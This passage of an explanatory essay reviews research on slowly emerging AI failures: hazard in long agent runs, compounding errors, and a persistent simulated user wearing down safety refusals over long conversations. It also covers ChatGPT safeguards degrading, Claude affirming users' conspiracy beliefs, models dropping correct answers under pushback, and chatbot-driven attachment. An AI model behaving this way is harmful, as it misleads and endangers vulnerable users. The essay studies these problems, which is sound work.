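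Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data, with about 41,600 and 24,000 runs, and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five most capable models in the older release, the data suggested that the hazard was neither constant nor falling. Zhao based this result on pairs of runs from different batches, because runs launched together may share a technical fault and fail together, which would look like a rising hazard.

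The newer release gave weaker results. Only five of its ten most capable models had enough runs from different batches, and three of those showed the same pattern. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people, none of the ten showed it. All these results depend on the assumption that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. If the longer task is more than twice as hard, the calculation gives the same result even if the hazard doesn't rise during the work. Zhao suggests testing the same task at several lengths to check this assumption.

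So METR's data don't show whether the hazard rises or falls during a task. The named models in the older group, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from 2025, and later agents may behave differently. A developer who has tested only the first hour of a run has little basis for assuming that the tenth hour is as safe.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler task to observe more directly what happens at each step. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models made almost no mistakes on the first turn.

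A model with a 99% chance of getting each turn right would have an even chance of a perfect record after 69 turns. The best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, fell below an even chance within 15 turns. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy by this measure still declined, so the models were making new mistakes more often, as well as carrying old ones forward.

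To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history. When they made all the earlier answers correct, many models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length itself was a problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. When they inserted wrong answers into the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even in those very large models. They call this effect self-conditioning. A model is trained to continue text in a likely way, and after a string of errors, another error is a likely continuation.

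The hazard concerns the first failure, before which the model has no mistakes to imitate, so the results with a correct history are more relevant to it. They suggest that the hazard rose for smaller models and stayed nearly level for the largest ones, at least up to turn 100. Self-conditioning explains why one failure may lead to many others in the same conversation. A developer who counts those as separate cases will overestimate how many conversations are affected.

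Self-conditioning also complicates tests that replay real conversations, such as OpenAI's Deployment Simulation. The new model continues a conversation that contains an older model's replies, including the older model's mistakes. The test may therefore show errors that the new model would have avoided if it had written the earlier replies itself, or miss errors that its own earlier mistakes would have caused.

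Self-conditioning did not appear in Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before they answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing old turns from the history reduced the effect in models without such reasoning. In a separate test, GPT-5 could do 2,176 additions in a single reply and still be right at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. The evidence comes mainly from a synthetic task, although the researchers also report self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests.

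### Conversations in which the user pushes back

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) measured how long models stick to a correct answer when a user keeps challenging it. The study tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 700 exam-style questions in 39 subjects. After a correct first answer, the model received up to eight follow-up messages that questioned or contradicted that answer, and its first wrong answer counted as the failure. The data included 36,951 turns.

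The researchers describe the risk as accelerating but don't report a value for the shape of the hazard. Their results allow a rough check. Of the 140 conversations they set aside for testing, 88 failed, on average in round 5.7. With a constant hazard and the same number of failures, the average would have been about round 3.9. The hazard therefore probably rose over the eight rounds, though this may be because the later messages were more persuasive.

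Abrupt changes between one user message and the next sharply increased the risk of failure. But Li and colleagues found that a large total amount of change over a conversation was protective, multiplying the expected time to failure by 1.4 to 2.6. This may be partly an artefact, because the total can grow only while the conversation lasts. They also report that conversations in the top quarter for total change had a median survival of only 4.2 rounds, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

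Eight rounds is short compared with 200 turns. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents (2026)*, which applies survival analysis to agents, stops at 20 steps. Neither study ran long enough to reveal a failure that begins at turn 50.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, gave three openly available models two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who persisted with the request, and a separate safety classifier judged every reply. Conversations had either six replies or 51, and the researchers ran 2,500 of the longer ones for each combination of model and request.

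| Model | Request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

These models would have looked safe or nearly safe in a test of only the first reply. The decline was 39 to 57 percentage points by the sixth reply, and another 16 to 23 points over the next 45 replies. A developer could have discovered this problem with slightly longer tests, but would have needed much longer ones to see its full extent.

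A model could give an unsafe reply and then return to safe ones, so the percentages aren't hazards. They also don't show that length alone caused the decline, because the user's persistence, the model's earlier concessions and the amount of text all increased together. Salmani and Lewis found that the simulated user's messages tended to become safer, according to the classifier, while the replies became less safe, so increasingly explicit requests are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The study covers two requests and relies on one automatic judge, so it shows that such a decline can happen but not how common it is.

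### OpenAI's safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI had reported a similar weakness in ChatGPT a year earlier. According to *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mentioned intent, but after many messages give an answer that violated its safeguards.

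The company wrote that it had learned this "over time", but did not say when it first noticed the failure, how many turns the failure took to appear, or how often it happened. By then, ChatGPT had been public for almost three years. Nothing in the description suggests that the failure needed that long to appear. If it can occur within one conversation, long enough simulated conversations could have revealed it in a day, provided that someone had thought to run them and knew what to look for.

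A week later, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that by October the company had rerouted such conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. It had also built a set of long conversations from real-world scenarios, chosen as likely to cause failures, and its latest models remained over 95% reliable on them.

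That still allows up to one failure in 20, but on unusually hard cases. OpenAI warns that error rates in its tests do not represent ordinary traffic, so a developer can't use the figure alone to estimate how many failures to expect per day in real long conversations. The developer would also need to know how often such difficult conversations occur, and OpenAI says these are hard to detect and count. It estimated that 0.05% of all messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, but cautioned that small differences in measurement could change its estimates considerably.

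In May 2026, OpenAI reported further training to help ChatGPT take earlier parts of a conversation into account. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others in tests with long single conversations. It doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% safe, or from 20% to 30%.

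The same update addressed warning signs spread over several conversations. Another model now writes short factual notes about serious safety concerns, which ChatGPT can use in a later chat for a limited time. In tests across conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. A developer can run two simulated chats seconds apart, even if a real user would leave a week between them.

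### What a simulated user cannot supply

A person who writes four messages a day in the same chat needs 50 days to reach turn 200. If the reply at that point depends only on the text so far, a simulated conversation can reproduce it in an hour. If it also depends on time, the tester can change the clock or leave the session idle, which would have been enough to trigger Claude Code's idle-session bug.

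The person may also have changed over the 50 days, and a simulated user that writes 200 messages in an hour can't reproduce that change. A developer can instruct the simulated user to write like someone whose condition is getting worse, and check whether the chatbot responds well. But that test assumes the deterioration, as does replaying a conversation with someone who is already dependent. To write realistic instructions, the developer would first need to know how real people change over months of use.

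## Which effects on users appear only after weeks of use?

The main experiments on how chatbots change their users have lasted two to four weeks. In that time people can tire of a chatbot or grow attached to it, but a harm that takes six months to appear would be missed. Surveys and conversation records cover far more people, some of whom have used chatbots for years, but the researchers did not control who used one or how much.

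### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) compared first use with repeated use in two linked trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered a survey a month later.

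The researchers varied how hard the chatbot tried to befriend people. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it processes text, because a participant can undo a written instruction to be friendly by asking for a different tone. They trained the vector on pairs of replies, one in which the model sought a relationship with the user and one in which it avoided doing so. Adding the vector made relationship-seeking replies more likely, while subtracting it made them less likely. The researchers set its strength with a multiplier between −1 and 1, using five settings to create five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of their own, while the cold ones were formal. In a separate test with 297 people, perceived warmth rose steadily with the multiplier and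 the replies stayed coherent.

Each participant got one of the five versions at random. The researchers also randomised the topic (personal and emotional matters, or UK policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, which made little difference to most results.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By session 20 the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19.

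The trial collected 37,556 of these ratings. A developer with a large service could collect as many in a day by letting 37,556 people try one version each, and the average lead would probably be very close to 11 points. A billion first sessions would only make that figure more precise. The ratings could not show that warm versions lose appeal and cold ones gain it, because nobody would have had a second session.

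People still preferred the warm versions at session 20, as they had at first, but the lead had shrunk and could not be assumed to last. If the gap had kept closing at the same rate, it would have disappeared about 12 sessions later, but it might instead have levelled off after the trial ended.

### Attachment without much benefit

Every Friday, participants rated how far they agreed with the sentence "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress. It rose by 1.9 points a week on average, while participants' sense of being understood by the chatbot fell by 1.7 points a week. Both changes were faster with warmer versions. The researchers compare this pattern with research on addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they enjoy less.

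The rise in distress is weaker evidence of growing attachment than the weekly average suggests, because most of it came in the final week. By then participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot, so the Friday sentence described a permanent goodbye. A trial that ran past the fourth week could show whether attachment had grown or whether people were responding to the end of the study.

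Other effects differed in when they appeared:

| Comparison | Early, or after one session | During or after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness, warm versions against cold | 11 points higher in session 1 | 4 points higher in session 20 |
| Reliance on the chatbot, emotional topics against political | 7 points higher in week 1 | 10 points higher in week 4 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts, emotional topics against political | 4 points higher in week 1 | 9 points higher in week 4 |
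| Intention to seek AI companionship, warm versions against cold | No clear difference a month after one session | 6 points higher |
| Belief that AI is conscious, warm versions against cold | No clear difference a month after one session | 5 points higher |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool, warm versions against cold | Already present in week 1 | 14 points higher on average, with no clear trend |

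Some effects appear in less than weeks. People decided within a week whether the chatbot was more like a friend or a tool, so a one-week study would have been enough to detect this.

People with daily sessions answered the questions in the companionship and consciousness rows straight after their last conversation, while people with a single session answered them a month after theirs. A single session may have had an effect that faded by then, or no effect at all. The researchers randomly assigned the versions within each trial, but they did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other.

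Conversations with warm versions improved people's mood slightly more than those with cold ones, but this advantage also shrank with repetition. After four weeks, the difference in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of ±0.05. The difference in loneliness and social contact was also indistinguishable from zero. These are averages, and a trial of 2,000 people would probably not include anyone with a harm that affects one in 10,000.

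At the end of the month, people who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The gap seems to come from improvement in the political group, since the emotional group was no worse off than people who had had only one session. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations may have taken up time that people could have spent better.

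The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their distress at parting had risen or fallen. For about 23%, distress rose while liking fell. The researchers estimate one additional person with this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional. The sorting uses only the direction of change, and even a healthy person's ratings have to go one way or the other, so the 23% is not a count of addicted people. The sorting is useful for comparing the groups, because chance should affect both alike.

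### How much people choose to use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a slightly earlier trial that also lasted four weeks. Its 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to conditions such as text or voice. In the paper's October 2025 update, these conditions had no significant effect on outcomes such as loneliness. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

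The null result matches Kirk and colleagues' finding on warmth. Over four weeks, the kind of chatbot seems to matter little for average well-being. The trial compared ways of using a chatbot and had no group that went without one, so chatbots may still have an effect.

The finding about heavy use is harder to interpret. Although Fang and colleagues ran a randomised trial, they didn't randomise how much people talked to the chatbot. Someone who becomes lonelier in week two, for reasons unrelated to the study, may start talking to it more. Heavy use and loneliness would then appear together at the end of the month, just as they would if heavy use had caused the loneliness.

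### Two weeks without ChatGPT

An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning AI use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT any messages from other devices. The researchers expect experiments with new users to become harder as fewer people remain who don't use AI.

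Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among people who went without AI for two weeks than among those who did so for one day. The two-week group also met more people in person and felt they had more support. The gap in daily social contact widened over the two weeks, so a three-day study would have underestimated it. Mood, general well-being and time spent working did not differ significantly between the groups.

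Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so companionship is unlikely to explain these results. Some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking a chatbot. The harm may come from losing many small conversations like these. A single request for a recipe wouldn't make anyone lonely, and nobody reading the chatbot's reply would find a fault in it.

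Two weeks after the experiment, the former abstainers were still less lonely than the others. They also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, which had not been the case on the last day of abstinence. Some of this may be because they were still using AI less, as they reported, although the usage data that some of them shared showed no significant difference.

The benefit of abstaining was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it did not vary with how much time they normally spent on AI each day. This fits a slow harm. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may gradually become part of people's routines, which would make account age matter more than daily use.

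The researchers grouped participants by tenure and intensity of use, then randomly assigned abstinence within each group. This makes the comparison between abstainers and others fair among both long-standing and newer users, but it doesn't make long-standing users comparable to newer ones, because people chose for themselves whether to open an account in 2023 or in 2026. If early adopters are more likely to work from home, for example, giving up AI might make them turn to colleagues more than it would other people, and it might have had the same effect in their first month with ChatGPT. People who didn't like the product will also have closed their accounts or stopped using it, so the oldest accounts belong to people it suited.

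Daily time also differs from dose, the total amount of use. Someone who uses ChatGPT for 15 minutes a day accumulates about 270 hours in three years, while someone who uses it for an hour a day accumulates about 60 in two months. So an effect of total hours could look like an effect of how long someone has been a user. The study also excluded anyone who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day, so it can't compare daily use with occasional use.

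The main result calls for some caution. Participants knew which group they were in, and the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for complying, compared with $5.71 in the one-day group. By the end, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. If the people who left differed in how lonely they were becoming, this could shift the comparison. The estimates stayed similar when the researchers adjusted for dropout, but they could adjust only for what they had measured.

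The experiment also provides little evidence of how long the loneliness took to develop. A two-week study could detect anything related to length of use only because participants had already been users for months or years. Loneliness that lifts within two weeks may have developed over two years or within two weeks of signing up.

### A year with AI companions

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up here. It surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later.

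People who talked to the characters most intensively at the start were more likely a year later to still be talking to them intensively, using them for companionship and telling them personal things, regardless of why they first came. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. A survey asking new users why they signed up would have missed those who began using chatbots for companionship later.

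Sustained engagement was associated with slightly lower well-being. Initial use one standard deviation more intensive than average was associated, through continued use, with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. The researchers found no separate link between initial use and later well-being.

The researchers suggest that chatbots displace human company, because the heaviest users at follow-up also spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. However, they measured in-person contact only in the second survey, a year after the first, so they don't know whether the people with little contact had seen more of their friends before. The data would fit equally well if people had lost touch with friends first and then turned to a chatbot.

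The study also missed the start of use, because everyone had used Character.AI for at least a month when they joined, and half had used it for more than a year. A change that typically happens in the first three weeks would already have happened before the first survey.

743 people did not return, mostly because they had left the website the researchers had recruited from. The most intensive chatbot users were less likely to return, as were people with higher well-being. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but a correction can't show what happened to the missing heavy users, the people one would most like to know about.

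### What a week of conversations contains

Companies can examine far more people than any of these studies did if they don't follow each person over time. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude models rated each conversation for how far it might distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, and for signs of emotional attachment, vulnerability and reliance. To protect privacy, the researchers did not link conversations by the same person.

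About 1,100 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. In some of these, Claude had confirmed a user's belief that they were the target of a conspiracy or had a divine mission. The rating for severe reliance, which is close to the made-up case of dependence in the first section, describes someone who cannot function without the AI and might write "I can't get through my day without you". More than one in 10,000 conversations received this rating, so the one-week sample contained at least 150.

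A large sample can reveal a slow harm quickly, provided the service has already been running long enough for the harm to develop. If the harm takes six months of use to appear, those months passed before the researchers drew their sample.

A dependent person probably has more conversations with Claude than other users do, so the 150 conversations don't represent 150 newly dependent people. If one user in 10,000 were dependent and had ten times as many conversations as the average user, about one conversation in 1,000 would come from a dependent user.

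The number of people affected at one moment also depends on how long the problem lasts:

share affected now ≈ rate of new cases × average duration.

If one in 1,000 users of a service is dependent on it today, it could be because 12 in 1,000 become dependent each year and recover after a month, or because one in 1,000 becomes dependent each year and takes a year to recover. Dependence harms 12 times as many people in the first case. A survey taken on a single day would give the same result in both cases, but following the same users for a few months would show which is happening.

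The effects of a conversation can also continue after it ends. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later returned to express regret, with words like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues could count this regret only if the user came back to the same conversation, so they treat their figures for actual distortion, such as 0.018% for actions, as likely lower bounds. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average, so ratings at the time would have given little warning.

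That set ran from late 2024 to late 2025 and showed the problem becoming more common, particularly after May 2025. The trend follows calendar time, and the people who gave feedback in December may not be the ones who gave it in January, so it doesn't show whether people get worse the longer they use Claude. New models, a different mix of users or greater trust in AI could each have caused the increase, and the researchers say they are uncertain about the cause.

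### Depression and daily use

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 20,847 Americans, conducted in April and May 2025, about their use of AI and their symptoms of depression. About 10% used AI every day. Their odds of at least moderate depression were 30% higher, according to a news-agency report carried by Malay Mail (2026). HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education site, adds that the link was strongest among people aged 25 to 64 and those who used AI mainly for personal purposes.

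Depression could be more common among daily AI users even if AI had no effect on anyone. In a hypothetical population of 20,000 adults, 4,000 are depressed, and 12.5% of those 4,000 use AI daily because they can't sleep or have nobody to talk to. Among the other 16,000, 10% use it daily.

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Share depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI daily | 500 | 1,600 | 24% |
| Do not | 3,500 | 14,400 | 20% |

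The odds of depression are 29% higher among daily users (500 people with depression to 1,600 without) than among the rest (3,500 to 14,400). These counts could arise if people who were already depressed were more likely to become daily users, or if everyone started out equally healthy and daily use made some people depressed. Surveying 20 million people instead of 20,000 would give a more precise percentage but still not show whether depression or daily use came first.

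Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that when someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the person may be using it because they are isolated, or both. Knowing which came first would not settle whether one caused the other. For example, a person who loses their job might start using AI in March to write applications and become depressed in May because they are still unemployed.

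What people used AI for also matters. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for scientists, wanted to know whether they had been seeking emotional advice, looking up facts or improving their writing. The same expert was struck that AI use and social media use were not correlated, which suggests that the link with depression is not explained only by some people spending too long online.

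The survey team has since moved from a snapshot to follow-up. In May 2026, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* that nobody had yet examined whether the relationship was causal. They used target trial emulation, which analyses several waves of a survey as far as possible like a randomised trial. The researchers decide in advance who would have been eligible, when exposure begins and which later outcome to compare. This ensures that AI use comes before the outcome and lets them adjust for earlier symptoms. People still choose whether to use AI, though, so an unmeasured event such as the lost job could bias this analysis too.

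Experiments that assign people to different activities avoid that difficulty, but they are smaller and shorter. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reproduces the abstract of one from 2026, which compared daily contact with a supportive chatbot to daily contact with a human peer. Earlier work had found immediate benefits from brief chats with a chatbot, and the researchers wanted to know whether daily use would reduce loneliness over time. According to the headline, texting a stranger helped more.

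### Skills that people stop using

Loss of skill may be the hardest effect to detect from first use. A translator still has all her skill on her first day with an AI tool. If she then stops practising, her unaided work may get worse over months, while the translations she delivers stay as good because the tool does more of the work. Neither her conversations with the tool nor her clients' complaints would show the decline until the tool was unavailable or made a mistake she would once have caught.

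To find out whether using AI reduces translators' skill, a study would have to test them without the tool, before they start using it and again later, and compare them with translators who never start. A single test would not be enough, because weaker translators may be keener to use AI. The later test would also have to account for recent practice without the tool, because someone who stops using it for a month before the test may regain much of the skill they lost.

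Sharma and colleagues give an example of a harmless loss of skill: people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. They would count a loss as disempowering only if the person needed the skill to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. By that standard, losing the ability to tell whether a chatbot's medical advice is plausible would be disempowering. It would also make other failures harder to detect, because fewer users would recognise a wrong answer.

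## What shortens or lengthens the wait among real users?

The waiting times calculated for slow harms assume that all users start on the same day, use the system equally and face the same hazard. Real users differ in all three, so a large service has a better chance of an early warning than those figures suggest. Among 100 million users, some talk to the chatbot for most of the day, some are unusually vulnerable, and some have had an account for years. A study of a few thousand people may include hardly anyone like this.

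### Heavy users

Suppose a failure occurs once someone has used a chatbot for a total of 180 hours. Someone who uses it for an hour a day will see the failure on day 180, and someone who uses it for eight hours a day will see it on day 23. If the failure instead occurs after 180 days, however many hours they use it, both will see it on day 180.

Some people use chatbots this much. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal* describes a woman with a ChatGPT-powered companion who was working with a therapist to cut her use from 15 hours a day to eight. At 15 hours a day, 180 hours take 12 days. Such heavy use is far from typical, even among regular users of AI companions. In a survey of 404 regular users, described in MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?*, only 15% logged on every day and more than 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour.

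Even if heavy users are rare, a large service could have many of them. Suppose that one user in 1,000 spends eight hours a day with the chatbot, everyone else spends one, and the failure strikes one in 10,000 of those who reach 180 hours. If 100 million people start together, 100,000 of them reach 180 hours on day 23, and about ten have the failure. The others reach 180 hours on day 180, when about 10,000 more would have the failure. The developer therefore has about five months to act on the first ten cases. A group of 30,000 users would include only 30 heavy users and almost certainly no case by day 23.

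This is the best argument that volume helps with slow failures, but it holds only if the harm depends on dose. A developer with enough cases could test this. If the harm does depend on dose, people should develop the problem after around 180 hours of use, whether those hours took three weeks or six months.

Heavy users also differ from ordinary users in more than how quickly they accumulate hours. Eight hours a day with a chatbot cuts into sleep, work and time with friends, while one hour doesn't have to. Someone who uses it for an hour a day also has the other 23 hours to recover, so 180 hours spread over half a year might do no harm.

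Heavy users may also have differed from other users before they started. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* interprets early findings on heavy ChatGPT use as a sign that lonely people are more likely to seek emotional bonds with bots. If heavy users in the example were ten times as vulnerable as everyone else, the ten cases on day 23 would be followed by about 1,000 on day 180, not 10,000. The early cases would still be worth investigating, but the developer couldn't use them to calculate the risk to other users.

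### Who leaves, and who is harmed first

People who dislike a product or feel it is harming them may stop using it before the harm fully develops. Suppose a million people start using a chatbot, 100 of them would develop a serious sleep disorder by day 180, and 400,000 people leave before then. If the people who leave are typical, 40 of the 100 are among them, and the company finds 60 cases among the 600,000 remaining users, which is still one in 10,000. If 80 of the 100 leave because they are already sleeping badly, the company finds 20 cases, or one in 30,000.

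Whether the lower figure is misleading depends on what happens to those 80 people. If quitting restores their sleep, the product really has caused fewer serious cases. If they get worse after closing their accounts, the company has no record of it. The company would have to contact former users to find out which happened.

With dependence, the bias can go the other way, because people who can't get through a day without the chatbot are unlikely to leave it. If all 100 dependent users stayed while 400,000 others left, dependence would affect one in 6,000 of the remaining users, even though nobody new had become dependent.

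The most susceptible people may also develop a problem first, so the first cases appear sooner but the later trend is hard to interpret. Suppose 1% of a million users are vulnerable and have a 10% chance of developing the problem in any month, while the other 99% have a one-in-10,000 chance. The first month brings about 1,100 new cases, nearly all among the vulnerable. By month 12, more than two-thirds of the vulnerable users have already had the problem, and the number of new cases has dropped to about 410. The hazard for the whole group has fallen by more than 60%, although no individual's risk has changed. A mixture of easy and hard agent tasks has the same effect.

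This can even hide a growing danger. If everyone's monthly risk rose by 5% each month, there would still be only about 540 new cases in month 12, half as many as in the first month. A developer might think the problem affects people when they start using the chatbot and soon passes, when the chatbot was becoming more dangerous to each person who stayed.

A growing service complicates this further, since new vulnerable people join every month. The total number of cases could keep rising even as the rate fell within each group of users who joined at the same time. Plotting cases by how long people had used the service would separate the two trends, but it wouldn't show whether the rate fell because people adapted or because the most vulnerable had already developed the problem.

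### Cases that would have happened anyway

Even a few confirmed cases of chatbot dependence are informative, because people who don't use chatbots can't develop it. But insomnia and depression are common without any chatbot use, so a developer has to compare the number of cases among users with the background rate.

Suppose an outcome affects one person in 1,000 each year, and researchers know this rate exactly. If the product has no effect, they expect E cases among the users they follow, and the actual count varies by chance with a standard deviation of √E. If the product raises the rate by a fraction r, they expect rE extra cases.

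The usual test counts a result as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from the expected number, which chance alone produces in 5% of studies. Researchers also want good power, meaning a high chance of getting a significant result if the effect is real. For 80% power, the extra cases must exceed the threshold by another 0.84 standard deviations:

rE = 1.96√E + 0.84√(E(1 + r)), so E = (1.96 + 0.84√(1 + r))² / r².

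For a 10% rise, r is 0.1 and E is about 800. At one case per 1,000 person-years, the researchers need about 800,000 person-years.

| Rise to detect | Expected background cases | Person-years needed | Time for 100 million users to supply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 | 36,000 | 3 hours |
| 10% | 800 | 800,000 | 3 days |
| 1% | 79,000 | 79 million | 9 months |

An effect one-tenth as large takes about 100 times as much data, so a large user base is very valuable here. But the last column assumes that someone records every case, and an AI company doesn't normally see its users' medical records. If the researchers also had to estimate the background rate from a comparison group of the same size, they would need about 1,600 expected cases in each group to detect the 10% rise.

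The table also assumes that the effect has already begun. If the product raises the rate only after six months of use, three days of data from 100 million new users would contain about 800 cases, none of which the product had caused.

Including the early months in the analysis makes a delayed effect harder to detect. Suppose researchers follow new users for a year, and the rate is unchanged in the first half but 10% higher in the second. Over the whole year the rise is only 5%, which takes about 3.2 million users to detect. Analysing only the second half would reduce that to about 1.6 million, but the researchers would need to know when the effect began.

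A rare harm can be especially hard to detect when it adds to a problem that is already common. If one person in 100 develops insomnia in half a year without a chatbot, and the chatbot causes it in one additional user in 10,000, the number of cases rises by 1%. By the same formula, about 7.9 million people would have to use the chatbot for half a year before researchers could expect to detect the increase.

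A larger sample does not correct a wrong background rate. If chatbot users would have had 1.1 cases per 1,000 without the product, comparing them with a general rate of 1.0 would show a 10% rise even if the product were harmless. With 100 million users, this false result would look almost certain within weeks. For small effects, choosing the right comparison group probably matters more than adding users.

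OpenAI's mental health figures show why a count of cases needs to be compared with a background rate. According to the news outlet Puck, the company announced in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed signs of problems such as psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. These numbers are large enough to justify strong safeguards whatever the cause. But a population of 800 million would include many people in crisis even without chatbots, so the counts don't show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed anyone.

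### When the model changes first

Developers now replace models within months, so a model may be retired before a slow effect appears. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives the model's release date as 23 April 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, gives the model's retirement date from ChatGPT as 14 October, 174 days later.

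Most people had less time with GPT-5.5 than that. The April release was for paying subscribers, and the lighter version, GPT-5.5 Instant, followed in May, according to Quartz (2026). Users of GPT-5.5 Instant had at most 166 days with it. OpenAI changed the style of its replies on 28 May, so they had at most 139 days with the revised version. GPT-5.1 was available in ChatGPT for an even shorter time, from November 2025 to 11 March 2026.

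Suppose a harm takes 180 days of exposure to develop, and exposure starts again from zero with each model version, as it might if the harm depends on one model's particular personality. Nobody could then have developed the harm from GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, even if the model would have caused it in everyone by day 180. Frequent replacement would protect users, but it would also keep the developer from learning about the danger, which might then appear unexpectedly if a later model with the same fault stayed in service longer.

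Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* explains that developers could keep using GPT-5.5 through the API, so other companies' products could expose people to it for longer than 174 days. Researchers could also keep testing its replies, though this wouldn't show how another week with the model would have affected a ChatGPT user.

Someone in the habit of asking a chatbot before every decision will probably keep doing so with the next model. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1, existing conversations automatically continued on newer models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the company similarly moved users who had selected "Latest" to GPT-6. Some users may hardly notice that they are talking to a different model.

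If exposure carries over from one model to the next, someone who started with GPT-5.5 on its release day reaches day 180 on 20 October, six days after the model leaves ChatGPT. If many early users develop the harm that week, the developer could easily blame the replacement model. Going back to the previous model, the normal response to a faulty update, would not help. Because the harm continued under both models, the developer might then conclude that it was unrelated to either.

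Comparing people who used different models could help identify which model caused the harm. If the replacement model causes it by itself, people who joined after 14 October should develop it as they build up exposure. If GPT-5.5, the older model, caused it, those people should not develop it, and the cases should be among people who used GPT-5.5. But every month of further use and every new version adds another possible cause, so the developer needs a record of which model each person used and when, not just the date they signed up.

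### Updates as natural experiments

A sudden update can make it easier to separate the effects of a product change from the effects of user tenure. It changes the product for many people on a known date, while their tenure increases by only one day. If their behaviour changes sharply then, their slowly increasing tenure is unlikely to be the cause. Researchers call such an update a natural experiment when they had no part in arranging it.

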